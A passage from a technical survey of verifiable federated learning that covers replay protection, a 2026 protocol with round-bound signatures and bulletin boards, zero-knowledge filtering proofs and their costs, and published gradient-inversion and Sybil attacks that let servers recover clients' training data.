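In their overview of 13 systems, Rizzini and colleagues say that zkFL protects against tampering with the global model and against selective dropping, but they don't mention replay. This omission is weak evidence that zkFL lacks replay protection, because the overview doesn't list that protection for any system, even the one that they say has it elsewhere in the survey. Neither survey describes a replay attack on zkFL. The published text shows a gap in the specification but doesn't demonstrate an attack.

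Sharma, Petrovic and Kaushik (2025) describe a later design with a similar name, *zkFL-Health*, a system for hospitals in which the server works inside trusted hardware and proves that it combined the committed updates correctly. They list authenticity and freshness as separate goals. For freshness, they want the proof to cover checks of round identifiers, nonces and timestamps. They also propose accepting only the first signed update from each client in each round.

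Sharma and colleagues specify their protocol less completely than its goals. They describe "round-specific commitments", but their formula for a commitment hashes only the update and a random number. They discuss replay mainly as an attack by malicious clients, who might resubmit old updates, and they respond that the proof ties the sum to the posted commitments. The proof shows which commitments the server used, but the system still needs the round checks listed among the goals to exclude old ones.

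### A record of each round

Rizzini and colleagues offer a more general way to describe what is missing. They model federated learning as a transcript, a permanent log that a bulletin board or a blockchain could hold. The log starts with a setup entry, which contains the public parameters, the initial model and a specification of the rules for training and averaging. Each round then adds an entry with five parts:

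- a tag that identifies the round
- the submissions, each with a client's identity and a "handle" for its update, which may be the plaintext update, a commitment or a ciphertext
- the set of submissions that the server admitted
- the result of combining them
- the new model, or a commitment to it

Anyone who wants to prove something about a round must refer to its context. For round t, this is

ctx_t = (public parameters, specification, model from round t − 1, tag_t)

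The tag uniquely identifies the round. The previous model links the round to the training before it, since an honest client starts from that model. The statement being proved must include both the tag and the previous model so that a verifier can detect evidence from another round or training run.

For the server's work, the statement has the form

(ctx_t, admitted clients, their handles, handle of the result, new model)

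In zkFL, the commitments serve as the handles. The statement also includes the combined commitment as a handle for the result, but it lacks the context.

Rizzini and colleagues then divide what someone might prove into seven claims. Four concern the clients (CL1 to CL4) and three concern the server, which they call the aggregator (AG1 to AG3). For each claim, the table lists the attacks they associate with it, the number of surveyed systems that cover it, and their rating of how easy it is to implement, where 5 is the easiest.

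| Claim | What the evidence should show | Attacks it counters | Systems (of 13) | Ease (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL1, data binding | The client's data matches a dataset it registered earlier | Breaking rules on data use | 2 | 4 |
| CL2, correct local training | The client computed its update from the previous model by the declared method | Model poisoning, free-riding | 6 | 1 |
| CL3, admissible update | The update stays within declared limits | Model poisoning, free-riding | 5 | 3 |
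| CL4, uniqueness | The evidence belongs to this round | Replay | 1 | 5 |
| AG1, correct admission | The server admitted exactly the submissions that pass the declared checks | Selective dropping, equivocation | 2 | 4.5 |
| AG2, correct aggregation | The server combined exactly the admitted updates by the declared rule | Tampering with the global model | 10 | 2 |
| AG3, non-equivocation | The server cannot show different results to different verifiers unnoticed | Selective dropping, equivocation | 3 | 5 |

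Uniqueness is about how the evidence connects to the round, while the other client claims are about what the evidence contains, so designers can combine uniqueness with any of them. For example, a month-old proof that a client trained correctly can still be true.

The server claims also depend on what the admission check covers because, as Rizzini and colleagues put it, they inherit whatever the checks on clients enforce. Suppose a round's list of submissions contains an old update, and the rule is to admit every update with a valid signature. The server can then admit the old update correctly, add it correctly and show everyone the same result. All three server claims hold, and only uniqueness fails.

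An independent log of submissions helps expose replayed updates. In Rizzini and colleagues' model procedure, clients add their updates to the log themselves as well as sending them to the server. If the server then used an older update, a verifier could see from the log that the server had left out the current one.

### Why only one system covers uniqueness

Of the 13 systems in the survey, 10 cover correct aggregation and only one covers uniqueness. Yet Rizzini and colleagues give uniqueness the top rating for ease and correct aggregation a 2, though they acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. They reason that evidence of correct aggregation has to cover every parameter of every admitted update, while the work of tying evidence to a round doesn't grow with model size or the number of clients.

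The one system the survey counts is apparently VerifiableFL, by Guo, Vaswani, Paverd and Pietzuch, which has the only entry for uniqueness in the survey's table of costs. VerifiableFL runs every task, such as training or averaging, in a protected environment called an exclave, which produces a signed record of the task. An auditor later links the records by matching the output of one task to the input of the next, and checks that the chain is consistent across rounds.

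The reported timings suggest that producing evidence of uniqueness adds little overhead. With four clients training the language model GPT-2 over ten rounds, it took about 0.69 seconds per round, compared with 5 seconds for evidence of correct aggregation and 866 for evidence of correct training. But these figures come from one system, which Rizzini and colleagues say was their only basis for inferring that the overhead is negligible. They also note that no commodity hardware yet provides exclaves. Because the auditor works after the fact, a stale update could influence the model before anyone discovers it.

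The count of one may be too strict. Elsewhere in the survey, Rizzini and colleagues credit three other systems with defenses of this kind:

- Sentinel has the random challenge described above.
- VPFL has clients publish a commitment to each round's update on a bulletin board, and the survey cites its combination of signatures and commitments as a way to detect duplicates.
- zkPPFL has clients prove that each stage of training starts from the output of the previous stage.

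Counting all three would bring the total to 4 of 13, but they don't all address the same problem. Sentinel protects an honest server from its clients. The proofs in zkPPFL, as the survey summarizes them, connect the stages of one client's training, which is different from showing other clients that an update belongs to the current round.

The survey's selection criteria also affect the count. Rizzini and colleagues included only systems that use zero-knowledge proofs or trusted hardware, so they left out the scheme by Zhang and others, to which Korneev and Ramon's observation applies most directly. One reason they give for excluding it and similar designs is that outsiders can't check the results, because verification depends on secret values that only participants receive. The other is that these designs can't connect the sum to a declared set of admitted updates.

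It is unclear why so few designers cover uniqueness when it is so easy to do. Rizzini and colleagues show that research has concentrated on correct aggregation, but they don't explain why the easier claims get less attention. Some designers may regard round numbers as an implementation detail, which would be reasonable if the server were honest. When it isn't, clients need to know exactly which message a signature covers.

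Newer work on proofs of training suggests that the addition is practical. The survey describes a 2025 system by Akgul and others that proves how someone fine-tuned a large language model. The system keeps a hash chain, in which each new hash depends on the one before, and adds the round identifier at every step. According to Rizzini and colleagues, this provides uniqueness with almost no added overhead as models grow.

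### Effects of stale updates

Neither Korneev and Ramon nor Rizzini and colleagues report measurements of how much a replayed update changes a trained model. The shift from 0.44 to 0.41 in the example is arithmetic for one parameter in one round. The effect on a real model would depend on how much the old update differs from the current one, how much weight it carries and how often the server repeats the substitution. A single old update among thousands might make little difference, but that is a guess about typical cases, and it may not hold if the server selects updates for their effect.

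Updates can also be stale by accident. A survey by Rizzini and colleagues mentions this problem in a neighboring field, where several parties each train a different part of one neural network. When the parties don't wait for one another, work piles up in queues, and some updates arrive after the model has changed. Some training methods compensate for these delays. The survey gives no figures for the effect of delay either.

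Even good measurements of accidental delay would be little help in understanding deliberate replay. Accidental delays have causes such as slow connections and busy machines, and although they may affect some clients more than others, no one directs them. A dishonest server can choose which client's update to reuse, from which round and how many times. Methods that correct for delay also need each update's age, which the server hides in a replay by presenting the old update as current.

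## A 2026 protocol with round-bound signatures and a public record

In September 2026, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues published a protocol in which each client signs the round number along with its commitments. Clients post their signed commitments on a bulletin board, and anyone checking the server's work takes the list of updates from the board instead of from the server. The protocol aims to provide uniqueness, correct admission and non-equivocation together. Rizzini and colleagues found all three in few earlier systems.

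The server also filters out updates that look malicious. It could use this as an excuse to leave out any update, so it has to prove that it followed the filtering rule. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed zero-knowledge proofs for checking how a server removes anomalous updates. Lesaignoux and colleagues want the proofs to hide which updates the server rejected, even from the clients who sent them. The server itself reads everything in plaintext, as in zkFL.

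### What clients publish

Each client first separates its update's length from its direction. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. For a model with two parameters, the update (3, 4) has a norm of 5, and dividing by 5 gives the normalized update (0.6, 0.8), whose norm is 1. The client then encodes these fractions as integers, again with the multiplier 2^λ.

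Each client publishes a Pedersen commitment to each normalized parameter and one to the norm, so a model with d parameters needs d + 1 commitments. Only the server receives the openings. It checks that each normalized update has the right length. If one doesn't, the server stops and opens the faulty commitments publicly so that others can confirm the client was at fault.

A dishonest server could skip this check for a client it is colluding with. To prevent this, Lesaignoux and colleagues offer an optional extension in which each client proves that its normalized parameters are in the allowed range and have the correct overall length, apart from rounding errors.

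### How the board fixes a round's inputs

Each client signs its commitments along with their context, including the session identifier and round number. Verifiers therefore reject an update reused from an earlier round, because its round number is wrong. In the server's proofs, the hash that produces each Fiat–Shamir challenge covers the whole public statement, the session and the round, so the server can't reuse part of an old proof either.

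Clients and the server can add entries to the board, and verifiers can read it. Each round has a deadline, and the round's input set consists of every validly signed submission that appeared on the board by then. Verifiers build the statement for the proof from this set themselves.

If a zkFL server dropped a client from both the sum and the statement, probably only that client would notice. In this protocol, anyone who reads the board can detect the omission. In the example modulo 23, if the server lists only the first client's commitment, a verifier who reads both commitments on the board computes a different challenge, and the proof fails.

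| What the server or a client does | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Replays an old update | The signature covers the session and round number |
| Omits an update | Verifiers build the statement from all valid submissions on the board |
| Replaces an update | The client signed the original commitment, which the server can't open to another value |
| Inserts an update | The server can't sign as an eligible client |
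| Submits twice in one round | Verifiers can tell that both signatures come from the same signer |
| Equivocates | Everyone reads the same board, which holds one set of commitments to the result |

The protection against equivocation also relies on binding. The server publishes a commitment to every parameter of the new average, then opens these commitments to the clients. To send 0.44 to one client and 0.20 to the others, as in the first section's example, it would have to open the same commitment to two different numbers.

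Lesaignoux and colleagues call round binding central to the protocol's security, but they refer readers to known solutions instead of specifying the format of the signed message. They also don't say which submission counts if a client makes two.

### Plain signatures and group signatures

With ordinary signatures, verifiers look up each client's public key in a directory. This lets them easily spot a client that submits twice, but it also shows them who took part in each round. Members of a small consortium may know this anyway. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest group signatures where participation is sensitive.

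A group signature shows that some member of a group signed a message, without showing which one. Verifiers normally can't tell whether two signatures come from the same member, as Garms and Lehmann explain in *Group Signatures with Selective Linkability*. But in standard schemes, a group manager or another authority holds a key that reveals the signer. Lesaignoux and colleagues propose using schemes without that key.

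Complete anonymity would let a client submit as often as it liked. Garms and Lehmann describe an existing remedy in which members choose a label for each signature, and the signature includes a pseudonym computed from the label and the member's secret key. A member who signs twice with the same label produces the same pseudonym both times, but nobody can link the pseudonyms a member produces with different labels. If the label is the session and round number, anyone can spot a double submission without being able to follow a client from round to round.

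Garms and Lehmann's own scheme keeps all signatures unlinkable until a central party, the converter, links selected ones on request. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite it among their options, but verifiers would depend on the converter to find duplicates. The schemes with labels seem a better fit because every verifier must make the same comparison in every round.

Group signatures prevent readers of the board from learning which clients participated. To hide this from the server as well, clients would have to send their openings through an anonymous channel. Group signatures also make it harder to notice if the key issuer has registered invented clients, because verifiers have no names to look up.

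### Proving the inner products

The server admits an update if it points in roughly the same direction as the sum of all the normalized updates. It measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors with opposite directions. This takes one comparison per client, whereas the number of comparisons between pairs of clients would grow with the square of the number of clients.

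Suppose three clients each send a two-parameter update, and the threshold is 0.7. The normalized updates sum to (2.0, 0.6), which has length about 2.09.

| Client | Update | Norm | Normalized update | Inner product with the sum | Cosine similarity | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.68 | 0.80 | Yes |
| B | (8, 6) | 10 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.96 | 0.94 | Yes |
| C | (3, −4) | 5 | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.72 | 0.34 | No |

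To get an inner product, the server multiplies matching parameters and adds the results. For client A, this is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.68. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine similarity.

Verifiers see none of these numbers, but they can multiply the clients' commitments for each parameter to get a commitment to the sum. The server also commits to each client's inner product, the square of that inner product, and the squared length of the sum. Its first proof shows that all these commitments contain the right values.

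The proof uses the homomorphic property of Pedersen commitments. Raising client A's two commitments to the powers 2.0 and 0.6 (as scaled integers) and multiplying the results gives a commitment to 1.68. The verifier doesn't know the exponents, so the server proves that these exponents are the numbers inside the commitments to the sum. These proofs are of the same type as the earlier proof that someone can open a commitment, so they don't need the large circuits that zkFL uses.

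### Proving the decisions without revealing them

Cosine similarity involves a division and square roots, which are expensive to prove. All normalized updates have the same length, so the server can square both sides of the comparison and prove this instead:

(inner product)² ≥ threshold² × (length of the sum)²

The formula applies to updates of length 1, and the integer version adds a scaling factor. Client A passes because 1.68² is 2.82, which is greater than 0.7² × 4.36, or 2.14. Client C fails because its value is only 0.52. The server must also show that the inner product isn't negative, because squaring would make an update pointing the opposite way look similar.

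For each client, the server publishes a commitment to 1 if it admits the client's update, or to 0 if it rejects it. The server's second proof shows that either the commitment contains 1 and the update passes, or the commitment contains 0 and the update fails.

A standard technique hides from verifiers which of the two statements is true. If the server picks the false statement's challenge in advance, it can fake an answer that verifiers can't tell from an honest one. The two challenges must add up to a value the server can't control, so it can fake only one answer and must give the other honestly.

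Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge that announcing the rejected clients would simplify the proofs. They hide the decisions because a record of who was rejected, and when, may be sensitive. In *Fantastyc* (2024), a design with several servers and a blockchain, the servers instead record which contributions they kept, and this record can be a basis for rewarding clients.

### Proving the average

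The third proof covers the new model. The server multiplies each client's hidden 1 or 0 by the client's committed norm, which gives 5 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C. Multiplying the normalized updates by these numbers restores A's and B's original updates and removes C's, so the sum is (11, 10).

The server must then divide by 2, the number of admitted updates, but announcing that number would reveal that it had rejected one. Instead, anyone can multiply the three commitments to 1, 1 and 0 to get a commitment to 2. For each parameter, the server commits to the rounded average z and proves that it fits the sum S and the hidden count m:

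−m ≤ 2(m · z − S) ≤ m

This holds exactly when z is within half a unit of S / m. Finally, the server opens the averages to the clients, who remove the scaling and obtain (5.5, 5).

The basic protocol weights every admitted client equally, while FedAvg gives more weight to clients with more examples. Another optional extension adds weights, but bases them on how similar an update is to the sum. The filter also checks only an update's direction. The third proof restores the update's original length, and none of the three proofs limits that length.

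### What the security theorem assumes

Lesaignoux and colleagues prove that the server has only a negligible chance of getting a wrong average accepted. They also prove that the public record reveals nothing about individual updates or rejections beyond what the submission details and the released average already imply. With only three clients, the average alone could reveal a good deal. The theorem assumes the following:

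- The commitments are hiding, and no efficient attacker can break their binding.
- The proof systems are complete and zero-knowledge, and a prover can't convince verifiers without knowing the secret values.
- The Fiat–Shamir heuristic is secure if one treats the hash function as perfectly random.
- Nobody can forge a client's signature, signatures cover the context, and each client can make only one valid submission per round.
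- The board is append-only and provides one unambiguous set of inputs for each round.
- Either the server doesn't help a client pass off a wrongly normalized update, or clients use the optional proofs that their updates are valid.

The cryptographic assumptions about commitments, proofs and hashing are common in this field. A quantum computer could break the binding property of the commitments, but Lesaignoux and colleagues note that a cheating server would need one when it computes the average.

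The protections against replay, double submission and equivocation come mostly from the assumptions about signatures and the board, and the paper relies on existing tools for both. Suitable signatures already exist, but a suitable board is harder to build.

### Bulletin boards in practice

Electronic voting systems use bulletin boards for much the same purpose, so that voters can check that the count includes their ballots. Hirschi, Schmid and Basin (2020), in *Fixing the Achilles Heel of E-Voting*, argue that designers have often treated the board too casually. They found attacks on Belenios, Civitas and Helios, three prominent voting protocols.

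*Verifiable E-Voting with a Trustless Bulletin Board* (Rausch, Huber and Küsters, 2025) summarizes one such attack. A malicious board drops some votes but shows each affected voter an altered record that still includes their vote, so they wrongly conclude that it counted. Using a board can therefore move the risk of equivocation from the party that computes the result to the party that publishes the records. Lesaignoux and colleagues assume that the board does not equivocate, but clients would have little reason to accept that assumption if the server ran the board alone.

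According to Rausch and colleagues, security analyses often assume a perfect board, where every submission arrives and appears immediately and all readers see the same list in the order of submission. No board on an unreliable network can guarantee all this. Messages get lost or delayed even when everyone is honest, and two people who read the board at the same moment may get lists of different lengths.

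Differences like these matter when a protocol has a deadline. If a verifier receives a shorter list than the server used, it builds a different statement and rejects an honest server's proof. If a client's submission never reaches the board, it isn't in the input set, so the server can leave it out and still produce a valid proof. The protocol needs a shared rule for exactly where each round's list ends and a way for clients to confirm that their submissions arrived.

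One solution is to run the board on several servers and trust that enough of them are honest. Rausch and colleagues explore another, based on accountability, and point to FabricBB, a board by Graf and others that requires no trusted servers. As long as nobody has found evidence of cheating, all readers get consistent lists, meaning any shorter list is the beginning of the longer ones. If readers get contradictory lists, anyone can use public data to identify at least one culprit.

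Accountability detects equivocation but doesn't prevent it. Clients could train on the wrong model for a while before anyone examined the evidence, although organizations that could face penalties would have a strong reason not to cheat. FabricBB guarantees only consistency, so submissions can still get lost.

Lesaignoux and colleagues name a blockchain as the typical example of a board, but the volume of data would be a problem. At about 33 bytes per commitment, 100 clients training a model with a million parameters would publish 3.3 GB each round. *Fantastyc* avoids this problem by keeping updates and models in replicated storage and putting only their hashes and the proofs on its blockchain.

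### How well the filter works

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the filter on three classification tasks. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters from many writers, Sentiment140 contains 1.6 million tweets with positive or negative labels, and Synthetic is an artificial table of numbers. They trained with 20 clients on Sentiment140 and Synthetic. For FEMNIST, the main text gives 30 clients and the appendix gives 50.

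Between 10% and 40% of the clients were malicious and used one of six attacks. In label flipping, they train on false labels. In Mimic, they all copy one honest client's update, which gives it too much influence. The other four (LIE, STATOPT, Min-max and Min-sum) alter the updates directly, and most are designed to do damage while keeping the updates within the range a filter would accept.

On FEMNIST, the filter classified every client correctly under five of the attacks. Under Min-sum, it classified about 91% of clients correctly when 10% were malicious, and about 81% when 40% were. The trained models still reached about 0.81 to 0.83 accuracy, compared with 0.8312 for ordinary averaging without an attack.

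The table shows how much accuracy each method lost on average compared with ordinary averaging without an attack, where 0.01 is one percentage point. The median's value on FEMNIST can be calculated from its other three values.

| Method | FEMNIST | Sentiment140 | Synthetic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAegis | 0.0115 | 0.0171 | 0.0261 | 0.0182 |
| Filter by Lesaignoux and colleagues | 0.0188 | 0.0299 | 0.0315 | 0.0267 |
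| Median | 0.039 | 0.0213 | 0.0241 | 0.0282 |
| Krum | 0.0303 | 0.0473 | 0.0467 | 0.0414 |
| Lomar | 0.1244 | 0.0618 | 0.1262 | 0.1041 |
| M3D-FL | 0.2824 | 0.1473 | 0.1559 | 0.1952 |
| SafeFL | 0.4527 | 0.0667 | 0.1368 | 0.2187 |

FLAegis is an earlier filter by some of the same researchers, who consider its operations impractical to prove in zero knowledge. Excluding FLAegis, the new filter has the lowest mean accuracy loss, 0.0267. But its lead over the median, which takes the middle value of each parameter, is only 0.0015 and comes entirely from FEMNIST, as the median lost less accuracy on the other two datasets. The filter's main advantage over the median is that it takes less computation to prove, since it needs no sorting.

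Some results were weaker than the mean. When 40% of clients used the STATOPT attack on the Synthetic data, accuracy fell from 0.92 to about 0.8. On Sentiment140, the same attack reduced accuracy from 0.80 to about 0.75, while accuracy with the median and Krum stayed near 0.79. All the tests used a fixed threshold and assumed no client dropped out. They measured only the filter and the averaging, and the researchers timed the proofs separately.

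### Proof times and model sizes

Lesaignoux and colleagues timed the Python prototype on a virtual machine with a laptop processor, using four combinations of model dimension and client count. They report that the server could generate the proofs, and verifiers could check them, within minutes, and that the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. The proofs for the inner products and the average grow in proportion to both the number of parameters and the number of clients. The threshold proof depends mainly on the number of clients.

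The prototype's settings limit how large a model it can handle safely. To prevent numbers from wrapping around, Lesaignoux and colleagues require that

d² · N² · 2^(8λ) < q / 2

where d is the number of parameters, N the number of clients and q the size of the group. The benchmarks used λ = 23 and a 224-bit group. With these values, d · N has to stay below about 740,000, which allows 7,400 parameters with 100 clients. The network for the Synthetic data fits, since it has 16,389 parameters, judging by its layer sizes, and 20 clients. The FEMNIST network doesn't. This limit is easy to raise, because reducing λ by one allows 16 times as many parameters. A 256-bit group with λ = 24 is enough for about a million parameters and a thousand clients.

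For models of that size, the appendix gives estimates instead of measurements. They assume faster software and a large cloud server. The last two columns show the additional time if clients also prove that their updates are valid.

| Parameters | Clients | Server generates proofs | Verifier checks them | Each client proves its update | Verifier checks all clients' proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
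| 100,000 | 100 | 1.8 min | 9 s | 16 s | 17 s |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 2.5 min | 1.4 min | 2.6 min | 2.8 min |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 6 min | 1.4 min | 16 s | 2.8 min |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 30 min | 14 min | 2.6 min | 28 min |

The paper estimates that, with 100 clients, ten times as many parameters would add less than 40% to the server's proving time, although the measured times grew in proportion to the number of parameters. It doesn't explain the difference. The estimated verification times do grow about tenfold.

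A million parameters is small for a current model, and even the larger digit recognizer in the original FedAvg paper had more. If verification time keeps growing at the same rate, checking one round of ResNet50 with 100 clients would take about 34 minutes. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, it would take a week, and the clients' commitments would fill about 23 TB.

Lesaignoux and colleagues have smaller collaborations in mind. They argue that hospitals training a model on MRI or CT scans could accept minutes or even hours of computation, because collecting and preparing the scans takes much longer. That is reasonable for one round, but the computation recurs in every round. Thirty rounds with a million parameters and a thousand clients would take each verifier seven hours, or 21 hours with the optional client proofs.

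The paper also suggests ways to make the protocol more efficient by revealing more. If the server published the sum of the normalized updates, clients could commit to a whole update at once, and the proofs would be shorter. But the sum could help someone infer information about the clients' data.

*PRoVeFL* (2026) reduces the work by using two servers. Each handles half of the parameters and checks the other's proofs, so the design relies on an honest server to catch a dishonest one. For a filtering method called trimmed mean, the check takes one exponentiation per parameter, however many clients there are. In the protocol by Lesaignoux and colleagues, verification work grows roughly in proportion to the number of clients, but clients and outside auditors can do the checking.

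## What plaintext updates reveal to the server

The filter that Lesaignoux and colleagues designed works only if the server can read every update. The clients' commitments hide the updates from outsiders but not from the server, because the server also receives the openings.

The papers on both of the main designs so far acknowledge this limit. Wang and colleagues seek secrecy only from outsiders and leave attacks by the server to future work. Lesaignoux and colleagues promise secrecy only from public verifiers and from clients that don't collude with the server, and they place the server itself "outside the privacy boundary". They list a server that learns too much as one of the three main threats to federated learning, along with malicious clients and a server that falsifies the result, but they don't address it because they consider it too much for one article.

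### How an update carries training data

Training changes each parameter according to its gradient, a number that measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the model's error. The gradients depend on the training data, and in the simplest case they contain an exact copy of it.

Take one neuron in a model's first layer and a single training example x, which is a list of numbers. The neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights W and adds a number b, called the bias, to get z = W · x + b. If e is the gradient of the error with respect to z, then

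gradient for the weights = e · x

gradient for the bias = e

Dividing the update's weight values by its bias value gives x. Suppose a patient's record x, scaled to numbers between 0 and 1, is (0.6, 0.2, 0.9), and e is −0.5. The client's update then contains −0.3, −0.1 and −0.45 for the weights and −0.5 for the bias, and dividing the three weight values by −0.5 recovers the record. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this also works for the common ReLU neurons, which output zero when z is negative, as long as the example activates the neuron.

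With more patients, the division gives a mixture of their records. If a second record is (0.1, 0.8, 0.3) and has the same e, the result is (0.35, 0.5, 0.6), which matches neither patient's record. Clients in FedAvg also take many training steps before sending an update. A client that makes five passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 50 takes 100 steps, and the server receives only the total change.

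An attacker can still search for data that would produce the update. In a gradient inversion attack, the attacker guesses the data, computes the update that guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until the computed update matches the client's. The attack fails if the search stalls before finding a match or if very different data would produce nearly the same update.

### Reconstruction, membership and properties

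Gradient inversion tries to reconstruct the training examples themselves. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) also describes attacks with narrower goals. In membership inference, the attacker already has a particular record and tries to learn whether a client trained on it. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a characteristic of the data, such as whether it includes a group of people with some trait unrelated to the model's task.

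The narrower attacks can do serious harm. If a clinic trains only on the records of patients with a certain disease, confirming that someone's record was included reveals that they have the disease. Evidence that reconstruction fails therefore doesn't show that an update is harmless.

### Reconstructing images

In 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han introduced gradient inversion, which reconstructs training data from gradients. Their public code targeted simple, shallow networks such as LeNet, according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025). In 2020, Geiping and others reconstructed larger images from the gradients of ResNets, partly by favoring guesses in which neighboring pixels are similar. In *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022), Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues recovered small images from clients that had split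 their data into several batches and trained on it for several passes.

Later researchers tested how well such attacks work in ordinary training. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, varied the number of training steps a client took on eight small images from the CIFAR-100 dataset. They compared the reconstructions with the originals using LPIPS, a score of how different two images look, and treated reconstructions scoring above 0.1 as unrecognizable. For an attack that adjusts the pixels directly, the score was 0.005 after one training step, 0.04 after two, 0.117 after four and 0.227 after eight.

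Most real clients take far more than eight steps. In the largest zkFL experiments, 32 clients split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so each had about 1,560. A single pass in batches of 64 would take about 25 steps.

Du and colleagues found that the attacks worked well only early in training, with images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels and batches of fewer than 30. A reconstruction could look similar overall but lack the private details. For example, a reconstructed clock had the right outline but not the right time. They also proved that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, some other batch produces the same gradient, so matching the gradient cannot identify the true data with certainty.

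Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, likewise found that several local steps make passive attacks much less effective. They also tested parameter-efficient fine-tuning, where clients train only a small number of parameters in a large existing model. Attackers recovered low-resolution images reasonably well but did poorly on high-resolution ones from ImageNet.

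Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker more favorable conditions: the update came from one image and one training step, and the attacker knew the label. Of five modern image classifiers in their standard ImageNet configurations, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognizable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the result almost entirely to noise. The attack also failed on three object detectors in their normal training mode. Small design choices had a large effect. One version of ResNet-18 leaked recognizable images and another did not, although they differed only in the order of operations within each block.

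These results are reassuring for large image models, but Valadi and colleagues tested each setting on a single target and excluded attackers that have learned what the clients' images typically look like. They also warn that common medical-imaging setups, with small networks and low resolutions, resemble the configurations they found vulnerable. Current proof systems are easiest to use with small models, so the projects that can most easily verify the average may also be among those most exposed to reconstruction.

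*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) qualifies the finding that extra training steps protect clients. In its experiments on fine-tuned vision transformers, with 16 private images per client and two to eight local steps, one attack kept improving as the number of steps grew. The images came from CIFAR-10 and were low-resolution, so this result is compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning exposes mainly low-resolution images.

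Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the local model weights might expose sensitive information through gradient inversion, and the project ended without an extension. Swedish policy has since become more favorable toward federated learning, provided that projects assess the specific risks. But the pilot used tables of patient data, and evidence about image classifiers doesn't settle how safe such data is.

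### Reconstructing text and tables

Du and colleagues thought the threat to language models was limited, but newer attacks recover much more text. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) assume an honest-but-curious server that receives the average gradient of a batch. Their method narrows down which words could have contributed to the gradient, assembles candidate sentences, and selects the combination that best explains the gradient.

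They tested it on GPT-J-6B, a language model with 6 billion parameters, using film reviews of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The table gives the average overlap between the original and recovered text, measured by ROUGE-L, where 100 is a perfect match. DAGER is an earlier attack.

| Reviews in the batch | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 73.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 76.4 |

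Li and Li still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128, and substantial information after clients had made several passes over their data. The attack also takes little compute on small models. With GPT-2, reconstructing a batch of 16 reviews took 11 to 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card. The attack may work less well if clients compress their updates or add noise, but Li and Li did only preliminary tests with noise.

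When the data is a table of numbers, an attacker can't tell by looking whether a reconstructed row is real. Diana and colleagues addressed this with a mathematical test that confirms when the attacker has isolated a single record. In their attack, a malicious server chooses the parameters of the model it sends out so that different records affect different parts of the update.

In the main experiment, a client trained a small, fully connected network on 2,048 records from US census income data. The server recovered every record exactly within 11 rounds and could confirm in the twelfth that all were correct. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even under conditions that favored it. After four rounds, that attack had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker couldn't tell which were correct.

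For the main results, the client took one step per round on all its data, which is simpler than ordinary FedAvg. But batch size offered no protection, unlike in the image experiments.

### Can clients notice a manipulated model?

Guo and colleagues consider attacks by malicious servers impractical because clients can detect the changes to the model. *Hear No Evil* (2025) presents a lightweight detection method and argues that, with such checks, these attacks are not a serious threat to practical systems. Diana and colleagues assume that clients run no checks, but designed their attack to be harder to detect than its predecessor by letting the model's parameters change from round to round.

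Kerkouche and colleagues point out that verifiable federated learning can keep a server from manipulating the shared model, which limits it to passive attacks. A proof that the server summed the updates correctly may therefore help protect privacy, even when the server reads those updates in plaintext. It does not protect against a passive server like the one Li and Li assume.

### When the server sees only the sum

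In the earlier example of secure aggregation, the server saw only 14, the total of the updates 3, 5 and 6. But if the server secretly controls the second and third clients, it can subtract their updates, 5 and 6, from 14 to get the first client's update, 3.

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) tests an attack in which the server picks one real client and fills the rest of the round with clients it controls. The controlled clients contribute zeros, so the sum equals the target's update. The server also manipulates the model to make that update more revealing. The attack doesn't break the cryptography, which guarantees privacy only if enough participants are honest, a condition clients cannot verify.

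The researchers simulated rounds with 50 clients, each holding 20 CIFAR-10 images, and varied how many of the clients were real. Every real client added a small amount of noise. The table gives the share of the target's images that the server could extract separately, although the noise made the extracted images less clear.

| Real clients, including the target | Images extracted separately |
|---|---|
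| 1 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 40.0% |
| 20 | 25.0% |
| 30 | 13.3% |
| 40 | 0% |

The accompanying text gives 95% instead of 86.7% for a target with no other real clients. Either way, a round with a few honest clients protected the target much less than a round with mostly honest ones.

Filling a round with clients the attacker controls takes money and access, but it is feasible. Boenisch and colleagues cite a research project in which Google employees added 189 simulated devices to the training of the company's phone keyboard. They also suggest that a few colluding employees could carry out the attack in occasional rounds and let the system train normally in the rest. A consortium of hospitals that know one another would be harder to infiltrate.

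Boenisch and colleagues describe another attack, by Pasquini and others, that gets around secure aggregation without the server controlling any clients. The server sends different clients different models, which it chooses so that every client except the target produces an update of zero. This is a form of equivocation, so a protocol that lets clients confirm they all received the same model would protect their privacy as well as the model's integrity.

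### Learning about clients from many sums

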